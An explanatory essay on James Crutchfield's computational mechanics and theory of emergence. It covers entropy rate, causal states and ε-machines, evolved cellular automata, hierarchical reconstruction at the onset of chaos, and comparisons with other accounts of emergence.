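# James Crutchfield on emergence, intrinsic computation and intelligence

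## What are these essays about, and how do they measure structure?

James Crutchfield is an American physicist at the University of California, Davis, who works on chaos, complexity and the question of what a pattern is. In essays he began writing in the early 1990s, he discusses emergence, the appearance over time of structure that nobody could infer directly from the rules governing a system's parts. For example, birds in a flock turn together without a leader, and ants divide their labour without a director. Physicists have long had good tools for describing perfect order and pure disorder. Crutchfield thinks they lack one for the mixture of the two found in most of nature, and he is trying to provide it with his theory of structure, computational mechanics.

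A puzzle about discovery motivates the project. Scientists describe experiments with the concepts and mathematics they already have. A result that fits these is hardly new, but scientists have no way of writing down one that doesn't fit and will probably blame noise. In "Is Anything Ever New? Considering Emergence" (1994), Crutchfield asks how anyone ever discovers anything "if it must always be expressed in the current language". He means the puzzle to cover organisms too, since an animal that has to anticipate its surroundings is also, in a loose sense, building models of them. Bedau and Humphreys reprinted the essay in *Emergence* (2008), an anthology of philosophical and scientific papers.

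Any model divides data into a part it accounts for and a remainder that looks random. Most of Crutchfield's technical work develops ways to measure both parts, because such measures are needed before asking how an observer could find a better division.

Crutchfield wrote the popular version first, drafting it in 1992 for *The Sciences*, the magazine of the New York Academy of Sciences. He later added citations and cut dated remarks to produce *What Lies Between Order and Chaos?* (Crutchfield, 2002). It appeared in the collection *Art and Complexity*, which the book's catalogue record dates to 2003. He answers the title's question with "Human innovation," in a passage quoted by a contributor to The Nabokovian (2018), a site for readers of Vladimir Nabokov.

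"Is Anything Ever New?" followed in 1994. Crutchfield (1994) calls it a synopsis of a longer work, without the technical details, in the Santa Fe Institute's abstract. The longer work, *The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994), grew from a talk in Japan in April 1993 and contains the mathematics and worked examples. A critique of it by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell led him to write the short essay. *Between order and chaos* (Crutchfield, 2011), a review for *Nature Physics* published online in December 2011 and in print in January 2012, has the clearest definitions and is the source for most of the formulas below.

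### Surprise and the entropy rate

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured the surprise of an event by its improbability. An event with probability *p* carries

$$I = -\log_2 p$$

bits of surprise. A certain event carries none, one side of a fair coin carries one bit, and an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries three. The average surprise over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy.

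Taking measurements one at a time is not enough, because they may depend on each other. Imagine a device that prints heads, tails, heads, tails for ever. Each symbol turns up half the time, so someone who only counts frequencies will find an entropy of one bit per symbol, exactly as for a fair coin. To catch the regularity one has to look at longer and longer blocks of symbols. If *H*(ℓ) is the entropy of blocks of length ℓ, the entropy rate is

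$$h_\mu = \lim_{\ell \to \infty} \frac{H(\ell)}{\ell}$$

The alternating device can produce only two blocks of any length ℓ, one starting with heads and one with tails. Its block entropy therefore stays at one bit, and dividing by ℓ gives a rate that approaches zero as ℓ grows. With a fair coin, all 2<sup>ℓ</sup> blocks are equally likely, so the block entropy is ℓ bits and the rate is one bit per toss. The entropy rate is the average surprise per measurement that remains once an observer has taken every correlation with the past into account. It is a property of the process, meaning all the behaviours a system can produce over time and their probabilities, not of any single string of results.

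### Causal states and the ε-machine

For the ordered part, Crutchfield starts from prediction. The most that an observer can do with a given past is to state the probability of every possible future. Two pasts may differ in a thousand details and still give the same probabilities, in which case the details are idle and the observer can forget them. Crutchfield therefore counts two pasts as equivalent under this condition:

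$$\text{past} \sim \text{past}' \iff \Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{past}')$$

Each group of equivalent pasts is a causal state. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, reduces the idea to one rule: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future." The word "causal" is slightly too strong, because the definition concerns only prediction, not what would happen if someone intervened in the system.

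Every new measurement lengthens the past, and the longer past falls into some causal state, perhaps the same one as before and perhaps another. The causal states together with these transitions and their probabilities make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine). Once an observer has it, the entropy rate follows directly. One takes the uncertainty about the next symbol *x* in each state σ, and averages over the states according to how often the process visits them:

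$$h_\mu = -\sum_{\sigma} \Pr(\sigma) \sum_{x} \Pr(x \mid \sigma) \log_2 \Pr(x \mid \sigma)$$

The same machine gives a second number, the statistical complexity, which is the entropy of the states themselves:

$$C_\mu = -\sum_{\sigma} \Pr(\sigma) \log_2 \Pr(\sigma)$$

Crutchfield measures a process's structure by the amount of information, in bits, that its causal states hold about its past.

A simple example for both formulas is a coin that is fair except that it never lands tails twice in a row. After heads, the next toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, but after tails it is always heads. Only the last toss affects the next one, so there are two causal states, "last was heads" and "last was tails". The process spends two thirds of its time in the heads state and one third in the tails state. The next toss is uncertain only in the heads state, where its entropy is one bit, so the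 entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit per toss. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the two-thirds/one-third split between the states, about 0.92 bits.

The idea builds on an earlier notion called "forecasting complexity", which the statistician Cosma Shalizi credits to Peter Grassberger in his survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*. According to Shalizi, Crutchfield and Karl Young made this notion fully operational by giving a procedure for finding the states.

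*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) proves three theorems that give reason to prefer the ε-machine to other models. First, no model predicts the process better. Second, no model that predicts equally well is smaller. Third, any other model that predicts as well and is as small is the same machine with different labels.

The argument, in outline, is that causal states discard only distinctions that make no difference to prediction, so they lose nothing of predictive value. If a rival model lumps together two pasts from different causal states, it must predict the future of at least one of them wrongly, because those pasts have different futures. A rival that predicts perfectly can therefore split causal states but never merge them, and splitting them takes more memory. If the rival needs no extra memory, it hasn't really split any states, and the two models are the same.

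These theorems apply to a process whose probabilities are already known. They do not guarantee that the machine can be found from a finite run of data. The machine is the smallest perfect predictor, but a much smaller model might predict nearly as well. Practical procedures exist for estimating causal states from sequences of discrete symbols. But *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023), which restates the three results, says the main drawback of the approach is the lack of a general-purpose way to construct an ε-machine.

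### The Prediction Game

Crutchfield teaches the difference between randomness and structure with what he calls the Prediction Game. He shows people a string of results, asks them to predict how it continues, and then asks them to draw a model of whatever produced it, using states and arrows.

Crutchfield begins with a string of nothing but heads. Its model is a single state with a single arrow leading back to it. Predicting that the next flip will be heads involves no uncertainty and requires no memory, so the entropy rate and the statistical complexity are both zero.

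The next example is a series of real coin tosses, and people take longer to answer. No prediction does better than half right. Somebody who answers "all heads" will also be right half the time, but that answer misses the fact that tails occur as often as heads. A better answer is another run of tosses from a fair coin. The model again has one state, this time with two arrows of equal probability. The entropy rate is one bit per toss, the maximum for two symbols, but the statistical complexity is still zero because past tosses don't help predict the next. Statistical complexity is also zero for every other process whose measurements are independent and follow the same odds. In the 1994 essay, Crutchfield makes a similar point about an ideal gas, which has an enormous number of parts. He writes that the gas is complicated but need not be complex, since randomness accounts for everything its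 molecules do.

The third string alternates heads and tails. It is easy to predict once one has spotted the repeating pair, but its model has three states. In the start state, the observer knows the rule but has not yet looked, and so cannot tell whether heads or tails will come up. The first measurement settles this and yields one bit of information. From then on the process alternates between two recurrent states, "heads was last" and "tails was last". It never returns to the start state, which therefore has zero long-run probability. The two recurrent states have probability one half each, so the statistical complexity is one bit, and the entropy rate is zero. In general, a cycle that repeats after *p* steps has a statistical complexity of log₂ *p* bits.

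That last formula gives the same statistical complexity to simple and intricate cycles of the same length. A cycle of 1,023 heads and one tail takes a line to describe, while a cycle made by tossing a coin 1,024 times and repeating the result for ever takes a page. Barring a fluke, both have 1,024 causal states and a statistical complexity of ten bits, because statistical complexity is the memory needed to keep one's place in a pattern. The pattern's intricacy appears in the ε-machine, the full diagram of states and arrows. Crutchfield says that the machine, not the number, captures all of a process's regularities.

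The review also describes a process that has four hidden states but infinitely many causal states, which form a fractal set. Its statistical complexity diverges, and Crutchfield treats this as the general case for models with hidden states.

### Why the shortest program measures randomness

A well-known rival measure dates from the 1960s. Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and others proposed measuring the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a million heads has a very short program, which only has to specify the symbol and how many times to repeat it. The program for a million alternating symbols is hardly longer. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there is no regularity to exploit, so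 the program has to contain the results.

| Process | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity (bits) | Shortest program for ℓ symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0 | 0 | grows like the number of digits in ℓ |
| Alternating heads and tails | 0 | 1 | grows like the number of digits in ℓ |
| Coin that never gives two tails running | 0.67 | 0.92 | about 0.67 × ℓ bits |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | about ℓ bits |

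The last column follows the entropy rate, and this is no accident of the examples. For almost every long string from a process with stable statistics, the length of the shortest program per symbol approaches the entropy rate. Kolmogorov–Chaitin complexity demands an exact copy of the string, accidents included, and in a long string the accidents take up nearly all the room. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield gives a rough formula for how the quantities fit together:

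$$K(\ell) \approx C_\mu + h_\mu \, \ell$$

The formula leaves out questions of averaging, but it shows that structure contributes a fixed amount, while the contribution of randomness grows with every symbol. For a million tosses of the coin that avoids double tails, structure contributes less than one bit and randomness about 667,000.

Another defect of Kolmogorov–Chaitin complexity is that no algorithm can compute it for every string. Crutchfield attributes this to using such a powerful machine as the description language, and he claims that causal states don't require choosing a language in advance.

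Crutchfield's measure treats a fair coin as perfectly simple, though one can fairly object that something has to produce the random results. He answers by describing a Turing machine with a source of random bits attached, so that its programs can call for a coin toss without spelling out the result. The program for a fair coin is then trivial. He grants that this makes statistical complexity relative to a source of randomness that is left out of the count, and that someone who studies where randomness comes from may want to include it. In physics he thinks this is seldom worth doing, since deterministic chaos and ordinary heat supply effective randomness throughout nature. The two measures serve different purposes, and his was to measure structure.

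### Useful and intrinsic computation

Crutchfield describes nature in terms of intrinsic computation, which he distinguishes from useful computation, the everyday sense of the word. In useful computation, someone sets up a device in an initial configuration, which serves as the input, lets it run, and reads the result off the state in which it settles. An outside observer has to interpret that final state as the answer to something. Intrinsic computation is the way a system stores, transmits and transforms information, whether or not the result is of use to anyone, and it requires no outside interpreter.

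In his 2017 history, Crutchfield divides the analysis of intrinsic computation into three questions. The first is how much of its past a process stores, which the statistical complexity measures. The second is what architecture it stores this information in, which the ε-machine describes. The third is how the stored information contributes to future behaviour, and here he points to the entropy rate, the rate at which the process generates new information. The alternating string stores one bit, in two states that swap at every step, and generates no new information, while the fair coin stores nothing and generates one bit per toss.

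Crutchfield says the method extends to systems such as dripping taps. The times between a tap's drops form a process like any other, so a physicist can ask how much of the past bears on the next drop, and how much uncertainty remains, even though the tap computes nothing useful for anyone.

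## When something new appears, for whom is it new?

In everyday use, emergence means that something new appears. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield starts from this definition and finds it too loose. Almost any system that changes over time will show something it didn't show before, so the definition excludes very little unless someone specifies what the "something" is and how it is new. He tests the definition on two familiar cases.

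In deterministic chaos, an exact rule fixes every next state of a system, yet the behaviour soon looks random. An observer can neither measure the starting state accurately enough nor compute well enough to predict what follows. A self-avoiding random walk goes the other way, from disorder to order. A particle crosses a plane in random steps, and the only restriction is that it may not go straight back. Its path is a fractal, with the same statistical character at large and small scales. (Strictly, a self-avoiding walk may not revisit any point, but the path is a fractal under either rule.)

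In both cases, the new feature is the opposite of what one would expect from the rule. But the chaotic system only moves from each state to the one state that can follow it, and nothing in the particle's rule refers to the shape of its path. A forecaster is surprised when predictions fail, and an analyst finds the self-similarity by comparing scales. Newness is therefore relative to an observer, but it isn't arbitrary, because anyone who measures a chaotic system with finite precision will lose track of it.

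### Pattern formation and the codebook

Crutchfield's second notion, pattern formation, explicitly includes an observer who identifies organisation in a system. His examples include the rolls that form in a heated fluid and the spiral waves in some chemical mixtures. He points out that scientists at first denied several patterns they now accept, including those of the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, an oscillating chemical mixture. The experiments behaved the same way before scientists accepted the patterns.

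Crutchfield compares the observer to someone who receives messages with a codebook already in hand. Any signal that the codebook can't decode is noise to the receiver, however much structure it has. A physicist likewise starts with concepts such as "spiral" or "vortex", chooses a statistic that would reveal one, and checks the data. Crutchfield complains that patterns are in this way "guessed and then verified", and that scientists hardly ever extract them from the phenomenon itself by a method with few built-in assumptions. For instance, when a new state of matter appears, nobody knows at first which quantity distinguishes it from the old one. Physicists think for an unpredictable length of time until somebody proposes a quantity, and if measurements support it, they add it to the codebook.

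Verified guesses are legitimate and make up much of science, but guessing and checking can't explain discovery, because it leaves out where the guess came from. More recent work has the same gap. *Reconciling emergences* proposes a statistical test of whether a feature of a whole system carries information about its own future beyond what the parts carry individually. One trial used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, in which small stable shapes can travel and collide. The type of shape passed the test, but the researchers first had to choose it as the candidate feature.

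### Patterns that the system uses

Traders in a stock market produce prices by buying and selling, and then use those prices to decide what to buy and sell next. This happens whether or not an economist notices the prices. Crutchfield calls this intrinsic emergence, in which "the system itself capitalizes on patterns that appear".

Crutchfield has in mind the efficient market of economic theory, where prices reflect all available information, and he regards their accuracy as essential to traders' decisions. But traders also act on inaccurate prices during a bubble, so prices and traders' behaviour can influence each other even when the prices are wrong. Inaccurate prices do lose the extra function that Crutchfield considers distinctive of intrinsic emergence, which in a market is pooling information that no single trader has.

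He goes on to claim that intrinsic emergence is the only well-defined notion of the three. He gives the argument in a few sentences, which amount to this:

1. A pattern is new only relative to an observer who detects it.
2. Suppose the observer stands outside the system. The act of detection is then itself a piece of organisation, this time in the observer.
3. By step 1, that organisation is new only relative to another observer, who detects the first one detecting.
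4. This observer needs a further one, and so on for ever, so the definition never settles whether anything has emerged.
5. The series ends only if the observer is part of the system, so that the pattern is new to something inside it.

Step 3 is open to doubt. "The spiral is new to this chemist" is a complete statement, just as a car's speed relative to the road is a complete measurement. It requires another observer only if newness is meant to be absolute. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that the observer has to be inside the system if emergence is to be a fact about the system alone.

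Crutchfield then defines emergence operationally. A process undergoes emergence if the way it processes information changes so that a distinct and more powerful level of intrinsic computation appears that was absent before. "More powerful" has a precise meaning in computer science. For example, a machine with a stack memory can match any number of opening brackets with closing ones, which no machine with a fixed number of states can do.

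Earlier in the paper, Crutchfield hypothesises that computational capability rises during intrinsic emergence and that the system can then exploit it, but the operational definition requires only the rise. By his own analysis, a simple equation tuned to the border between regular and chaotic behaviour needs a more powerful kind of machine to describe it. The equation would therefore meet the definition, even though it lacks the exploitation described in the hypothesis, because nothing in it uses the added capability.

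### Is the inner observer any less subjective?

The paper's abstract calls defining structure and detecting emergence "inherently subjective", while its final part describes intrinsic emergence as nonsubjective. The two statements are compatible up to a point, because a fact can hold independently of the investigator whose particular concepts and instruments are needed to find it. A heart pumped blood before any physiologist understood it, and a price can guide traders whether or not anyone studies the market.

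The inner observer is harder to identify. Crutchfield defines it as a part of the system with enough information processing to take advantage of the patterns. This part need not contain anything that looks like a model, so an outsider may have to "excavate" the model by inferring that the part has a memory, responds differently in different surroundings, and makes decisions. Traders clearly fit the definition. People could reasonably disagree about where the observer begins and ends in a cell or an ant colony, and the definition gives them no procedure for settling it. Crutchfield has replaced a subjective judgement about whether there is a pattern with one about whether anything in the system uses it. This is progress if there is a way to test for use, and an experiment with very simple artificial systems suggests one.

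### The evolved cellular automata

Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1995. A companion paper by Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield, *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, describes the experiment generation by generation.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once by the same rule. Here the row had 149 cells joined in a ring, each either black (1) or white (0), and each cell's next colour depended on its own colour and those of the three neighbours on each side. Seven cells can be coloured in 128 ways, so a rule lists 128 next colours, one for each arrangement, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible rules. The task was to turn the whole ring black if most cells started black and white if most started white, with no ties possible because the number of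 cells was odd.

In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das point out that an ordinary computer does this task trivially by counting. The ring has no central counter, and each cell has information about only seven cells. The obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority colour of its neighbourhood, never succeeded in their tests. It produces solid blocks of black and white, and the boundaries between them don't move. There is also a proof that no two-colour rule with a fixed neighbourhood can do the task perfectly on rings of every size.

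The researchers searched for rules with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection:

- Each run began with 100 random rules.
- The program tried every rule on 100 starting rows and scored it by the fraction it got right, with no credit for a nearly uniform ring.
- It copied the best 20 rules unchanged into the next generation.
- It made the other 80 by splicing together pairs of the best rules and flipping two random entries in each result.

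There were 300 runs, usually of 50 generations each. In most of them, evolution settled on a crude strategy of expanding any large enough block of black and otherwise turning everything white (or the same with the colours reversed). A big black block is fair evidence of a black majority, but detecting one requires only local information. In seven runs the algorithm found a better strategy.

Das and colleagues ran a harder test on 10,000 rows in which each cell was equally likely to be black or white, so most rows had nearly equal numbers of each. They also tried the rules on larger rings. A rule that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

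| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Block expansion (evolved) | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Best particle rule (evolved) | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule (designed by people) | 81.6% | 76.6% | 75.7% |

On the largest ring, block expansion is no better than guessing, because evolution had tuned the critical block size for a ring of 149 cells. The best evolved rule's accuracy drops by only a few points.

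It works through the boundaries between regions that soon form on the ring. Some regions are black, some are white, and some alternate black and white, which looks like a checkerboard when successive rows are drawn one below another. If a boundary stays narrow as it moves, the researchers call it a particle. Each type of particle travels at a fixed speed, and when two particles collide, they either destroy each other or produce another type.

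The simplest case is a ring with one white stretch and one black stretch. Where white lies to the left of black, a checkerboard forms between them, and its two edges move outwards at one cell per step, one into the white and the other into the black. The boundary where black lies to the left of white stays still. The edge crossing the shorter stretch reaches that boundary first. If the shorter stretch is white, the collision produces a new particle with black behind it, which moves back across the checkerboard at three cells per step, catches up with the other edge and leaves the ring entirely black. If the shorter stretch is black, the mirror image happens and the ring turns white. The motion of the edges therefore compares the lengths of the two stretches, though no single cell has information about either length.

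*Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1998) tested this kind of explanation by building models that contain only the particles and their interactions. The models' estimated scores were close to the actual automata's scores, which is good evidence that the particles carry out the computation and aren't just a vivid way to describe it.

### Who set the task?

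In the best run, the checkerboard pattern appeared before it was useful. For seven generations, the best rules gave the same answer whatever the input and scored 50% on the evolutionary test. In generation 8, a rule scoring about 61% produced checkerboard regions, but they did not help its score, which hardly changed when Das and colleagues altered one of the entries that sustain the checkerboard. In generation 13, the score jumped to 82% and collisions with the checkerboard's edges began to affect the answer. By generation 16, a checkerboard grew spontaneously from the boundary between white and black, and the score was 89%. In generation 18, the opposite boundary stopped drifting, which made the race between the checkerboard's edges fair, and the score reached 98%.

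So the checkerboard existed for several generations before it had a function. An outside observer could have seen it in generation 8, when it was only pattern formation. Deleting a pattern and seeing what else changes is a fairly objective way to tell whether a system uses it. This test doesn't require deciding whether cells "observe" anything.

However, people chose the score used to measure the changes. Crutchfield and colleagues say that a genetic algorithm works with an externally imposed measure of fitness, and they picked this task because it requires collective behaviour. Only someone who knows the question can read a black ring as the answer "mostly black". Nothing in the ring gains from a correct answer, whereas traders gain from a good price.

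If the system's boundary is drawn around both the automata and the selection procedure, the particles do seem to matter within the system, because rules with useful particles leave more copies of themselves. Nobody designed the particles or rewarded them directly, but the purpose they serve still came from outside. The experiment shows that blind selection can give a function to a pattern that had none. Full intrinsic emergence would require the system's own activity to determine what counts as working, as it does when organisms compete to survive.

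### Emergence without an observer

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau avoids these questions by leaving observers out. He calls a property of a whole weakly emergent if it follows from complete information about the parts and their rules, but only by simulating them step by step. One of his examples is the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life that expands, throws off debris and settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau says the only way to find out whether it stops growing is to run it. If no shortcut exists, even a calculator of unlimited speed has to go through the steps, so his claim doesn't depend on how fast people are or which formulas they have found.

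In *Emergence Made Ontological?*, Huneman (2008) defends this criterion as objective. He cites a proof about a family of linked automata. Their future is easy to compute under some rules, but under others the prediction problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists expect no fast general method, and greater intelligence wouldn't remove this difference.

But Huneman also sees that the criterion admits too much, since a simulation with no shortcut can end in a random mess. To pick out the interesting cases, he uses Crutchfield's method of analysing an automaton into regions and particles. The criterion also excludes some orderly patterns. A row of alternating black and white cells that all swap colour at every step has a clear pattern, but one can predict it just from whether the number of steps is odd or even.

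For Crutchfield, a pattern reduces the computation needed for prediction, whereas Bedau's weak emergence requires that this computation can't be reduced. The particle models of the evolved automata estimate a rule's performance without updating every cell. To that extent, they make the performance look less emergent by Bedau's standard, although the particles are exactly what emerged by Crutchfield's. Bedau's account describes how hard it is to work out the whole from its parts, but not what the whole's patterns are useful for, so it can't replace Crutchfield's third notion.

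Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, take the opposite view to Bedau and hold that emergence always depends on an observer. They describe the observer as a set of detectors, devices that answer yes or no to an input. Emergence happens when a new detector *D*<sub>k</sub> switches on and the description of the system gets shorter as a result:

$$C_{t+\Delta t}(S \mid T, D_1, \dots, D_k) < C_t(S \mid T, D_1, \dots, D_{k-1})$$

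Here *C* is the complexity of describing the system *S* with the tools *T* and the detectors listed. For example, someone who recognises a spoken word can forget its separate sounds. Bonabeau and Dessalles conclude that emergence takes place wholly on the observer's side and that nothing would emerge without human beings.

Their definition doesn't support the part about human beings. They allow the observer to be a computing device or a grammar, and a detector can be any device that gives a yes-or-no response. A trader's rule to sell below a certain price would qualify, and it is part of the market whose prices it helps to set. With such detectors, their account allows for intrinsic emergence, but it still makes emergence relative to the tools of description. Crutchfield's account has the same dependence, because an observer inside a system also has a codebook that may lack an entry for what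 has just appeared.

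## How can an observer find a pattern its present language cannot express?

An observer whose codebook lacks an entry for a pattern still has the measurements and usually a model that fits them badly. Crutchfield proposes looking for the missing entry in how that model fails.

### The modelling dilemma

A good model is small and makes few errors, but a scientist can't pursue either aim alone. The smallest model is an empty one, which leaves all the data unexplained. The surest way to remove every error is to use the data themselves as the model, which explains nothing. Statisticians often compromise by choosing the model with the lowest total of

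$$\text{size of the model} + \text{size of the remaining error}$$

with both counted in bits. The size of the winning model then looks like a fair measure of the structure in the data.

In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield objects that a model's size depends on the language it is written in. To match brackets, for example, a finite-state machine needs a separate state for each depth of nesting, and infinitely many if the nesting has no limit. A machine with a stack can match them at every depth, and its description is short.

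Crutchfield calls each such language a model class, and he borrows these classes from computer science. Some contain machines with only a fixed number of states, while others add a counter, a stack, a queue or the freely accessible memory of a Turing machine. Some pairs of classes can't be ranked, because each can describe patterns that the other can't. An observer who knows only finite-state machines and tries to model nested brackets will find that the best model keeps growing as more data come in. Crutchfield takes this growth as the sign that the observer's language is wrong.

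### Moving up a level

His procedure for acting on the sign is hierarchical reconstruction:

1. Take the raw data as the lowest-level model. It is perfectly accurate and barely deserves the name.
2. Build a model one level up by grouping the states of the lower model. States belong together if the same things follow them with the same probabilities.
3. Make the new model more accurate by using more data and longer stretches of the past, and record its size each time.
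4. If the size settles down, stop.
5. If the size keeps growing, look for regularities among groups of states in this series of ever larger models, and return to step 2 with those groups as the new states.

The procedure stops early for a coin that never lands tails twice running. The raw record grows with every toss. A tree of all possible runs also keeps growing, with two runs of one toss, three of two, five of three and eight of four. But grouping the tree's branches by what follows them leaves two causal states, "last was heads" and "last was tails", however long the runs become. Crutchfield therefore widens his definition of an ε-machine to the smallest model at the least powerful level that gives a finite description.

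An observer with limited memory can't wait for its model to become infinite before changing to a new class of model. Crutchfield therefore sets a threshold of innovation, which the observer reaches when the model's size approaches the observer's capacity. If the observer doesn't change model class then, some lawful part of the environment will look "forever random" to it. Crutchfield adds that the observer may still live perfectly well, since houseflies live in the same environment as humans.

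An observer with room for a thousand states cannot use the threshold to tell a process with a million causal states from one with infinitely many. Running out of room is a reason to search for a new class, but it does not guarantee that a better one exists.

### The infinite machine at the onset of chaos

Crutchfield's main example is the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

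$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

As the parameter *r* rises above 3, the numbers settle into a cycle of two values, then four, then eight, and so on. The doublings come at ever smaller increases in *r* and converge near *r* = 3.57, where chaos begins. Crutchfield sets *r* to this value and records only whether each number is below one half (0) or not (1). At one window length (the number of consecutive measurements the method uses), he gets a machine with 47 states. The number of states grows without bound as the window gets longer.

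The reason why is visible in the string itself, which can begin 1011101010111011. Every second symbol is a 1. With those removed, every second remaining symbol is a 0. With those removed too, every second remaining symbol is a 1, and so on forever. An observer who keeps track of two positions in the pattern can predict half the symbols with certainty. Four positions are enough for three quarters and eight for seven eighths, but no finite number is enough for all of them.

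The same arithmetic shows how much randomness an observer wrongly sees by staying with finite-state machines. The true entropy rate is zero, because the whole past determines the next symbol. An observer who only counts frequencies finds that two thirds of the symbols are 1s and estimates the entropy rate at 0.92 bits per symbol. Keeping track of two positions lowers the estimate to 0.46 bits, and four positions to 0.23. Each doubling of the number of states halves the estimate, but no finite number brings it to zero. Crutchfield warns that an observer limited to these machines will judge the system more random and less complex than it is.

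To find a finite description, he looks at how the machines grow. Many of the 47 states lie on chains along which only one symbol can come next. He replaces each chain with the string of symbols it produces, which leaves the states where the machine branches. The strings between them come in pairs, and each pair is twice as long as the one before. Two registers are enough to generate them all. One starts with A = 0 and B = 1, and at every step replaces both at once, using their old contents:

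$$A \to BB, \qquad B \to BA$$

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 3 | 10111011 | 10111010 |

The two strings in each row differ only in their last symbol. Both begin with the old B, then one adds another copy of the old B and the other adds the old A, and those two also differ only in their last symbol. An observer reading one of these strings therefore can't tell which it is until the final symbol. A finite machine with these two registers can replace the infinite one.

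One drawback of the registers is that their contents double in length at each step, whereas the logistic map produces one symbol at a time. Crutchfield also gives an equivalent machine, a nested stack automaton. A stack gives access only to its top item. This machine can open a new stack inside an existing one, but it must finish with the inner stack before moving further up the outer one. This suits strings built from shorter strings, which are themselves built from shorter ones. The machine also shows how the system's infinite memory is organised. At the onset of chaos, the logistic map has more computing power than any finite-state machine but far less than a universal computer.

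Crutchfield repeats the analysis for a model of two coupled oscillators whose frequencies are in the golden ratio. The number of states again grows without limit, and two registers again give a finite description, this time with A → AB and B → A. If A starts as 1 and B as 0, register A becomes 10, then 101, then 10110, and its length follows the Fibonacci numbers.

### Are these the levels of nature?

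In his 1972 essay "More is different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that nature has levels, such as particles, atoms and molecules, each with properties that the physics of the level below doesn't directly determine. He left open how different two levels have to be. In his 2012 review, Crutchfield answers that a new level begins where the statistical complexity of the old one diverges. At the onset of chaos, the raw string never repeats, so an observer moves up to causal states. There are infinitely many of these, so the observer groups them into "meta-causal states", which make the description finite.

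Crutchfield calls this a general principle, but he works through only one case, the onset of chaos. He doesn't calculate a divergence between quarks and nuclei, or between atoms and molecules.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, also build levels from causal states, but with a different criterion. A coarser process computed from a detailed one is a self-contained level if knowing the detailed past doesn't improve predictions of the coarse future. In one example, a walker hops at random around a network of tightly linked communities, say two with 10 nodes and three with 20. Predicting the walker's next community requires knowing its present community but not its exact node, and the size of the present community is enough to predict the size of the next. Nodes, communities and community sizes therefore form three nested levels. Rosas and colleagues prove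 that the self-contained levels of any system form a lattice, an ordering in which some levels are coarser versions of others and some pairs have no such relation.

The two criteria are met in different cases. A finite-state machine describes the walker exactly at every level, so nothing diverges, and Crutchfield's criterion gives no reason to move beyond it. At the onset of chaos, the two-register rule generates the same symbols in a stronger language, without discarding any detail. Anderson's levels seem closer to those of Rosas and colleagues, because a chemist can ignore quarks without needing more powerful mathematics.

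But Rosas and colleagues work only with deterministic automata and leave other classes of machine to future research, so their theory doesn't cover a change of language. They also warn that large ε-machines are hard to estimate from data, which limits Crutchfield's approach in practice too.

### The step that grouping leaves out

An algorithm can group states by what follows them. But the registers A and B, and the idea of rewriting their contents, weren't among the states to be grouped. Crutchfield says "simple inspection" of the machine reveals the rule, which means a person noticed it.

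Crutchfield says that every innovation contains some undetermined discovery, because nobody has a complete, ordered list of the basic elements of computation. He calls this part small and says that grouping removes a substantial fraction of the search, but he doesn't measure either. The example gives him some support, because a person looking at a bare string of 0s and 1s could try almost any rule, whereas pairs of strings that double in length suggest only a few.

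It is also a favourable case, because the solution already existed. The biologist Aristid Lindenmayer had introduced rewriting rules of this kind in the 1960s to model growing plants, and nested stack automata were already a known type of machine. Choosing a suitable language from a catalogue is an achievement, but it is easier than inventing one, and the original puzzle was about observers who have no catalogue to choose from.

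### Does structure depend on the observer's language?

In 1994, Crutchfield defined complexity as the size of the smallest description in a chosen vocabulary, and pointed out that different vocabularies typically give different sizes. In the 2012 review, he claims that causal states require no choice of language, and calls this "representational independence."

The two claims apply to different steps. Once the probabilities of all possible strings of measurements are known, there is only one way to group pasts that have the same future. These groups, the causal states, don't depend on the choice of language. But when there are infinitely many of them, a finite description does depend on that choice, and the review itself uses a nested stack automaton at that point.

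There is an earlier choice too, of what to measure. In 1994, Crutchfield sets the logistic map to *r* = 4, where it is fully chaotic. With the dividing line at one half, the readings are those of a fair coin, with one causal state and no statistical complexity. He then moves the line to about 0.85, and a 0 now marks the numbers above it. A 0 can no longer follow a 0. After *c* successive 1s, the probability that the next symbol is a 0 is

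$$\Pr(0 \mid c) = \frac{c}{2(c+1)}$$

which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching one half without reaching it. Each count has a different probability and so forms its own causal state, which means there are infinitely many. A single state with a counter attached describes them all. The equation is the same as before, and only the instrument has changed. Rosas and colleagues give a similar case, in which merging two readings of a three-state process produces a coarser process with infinitely many causal states.

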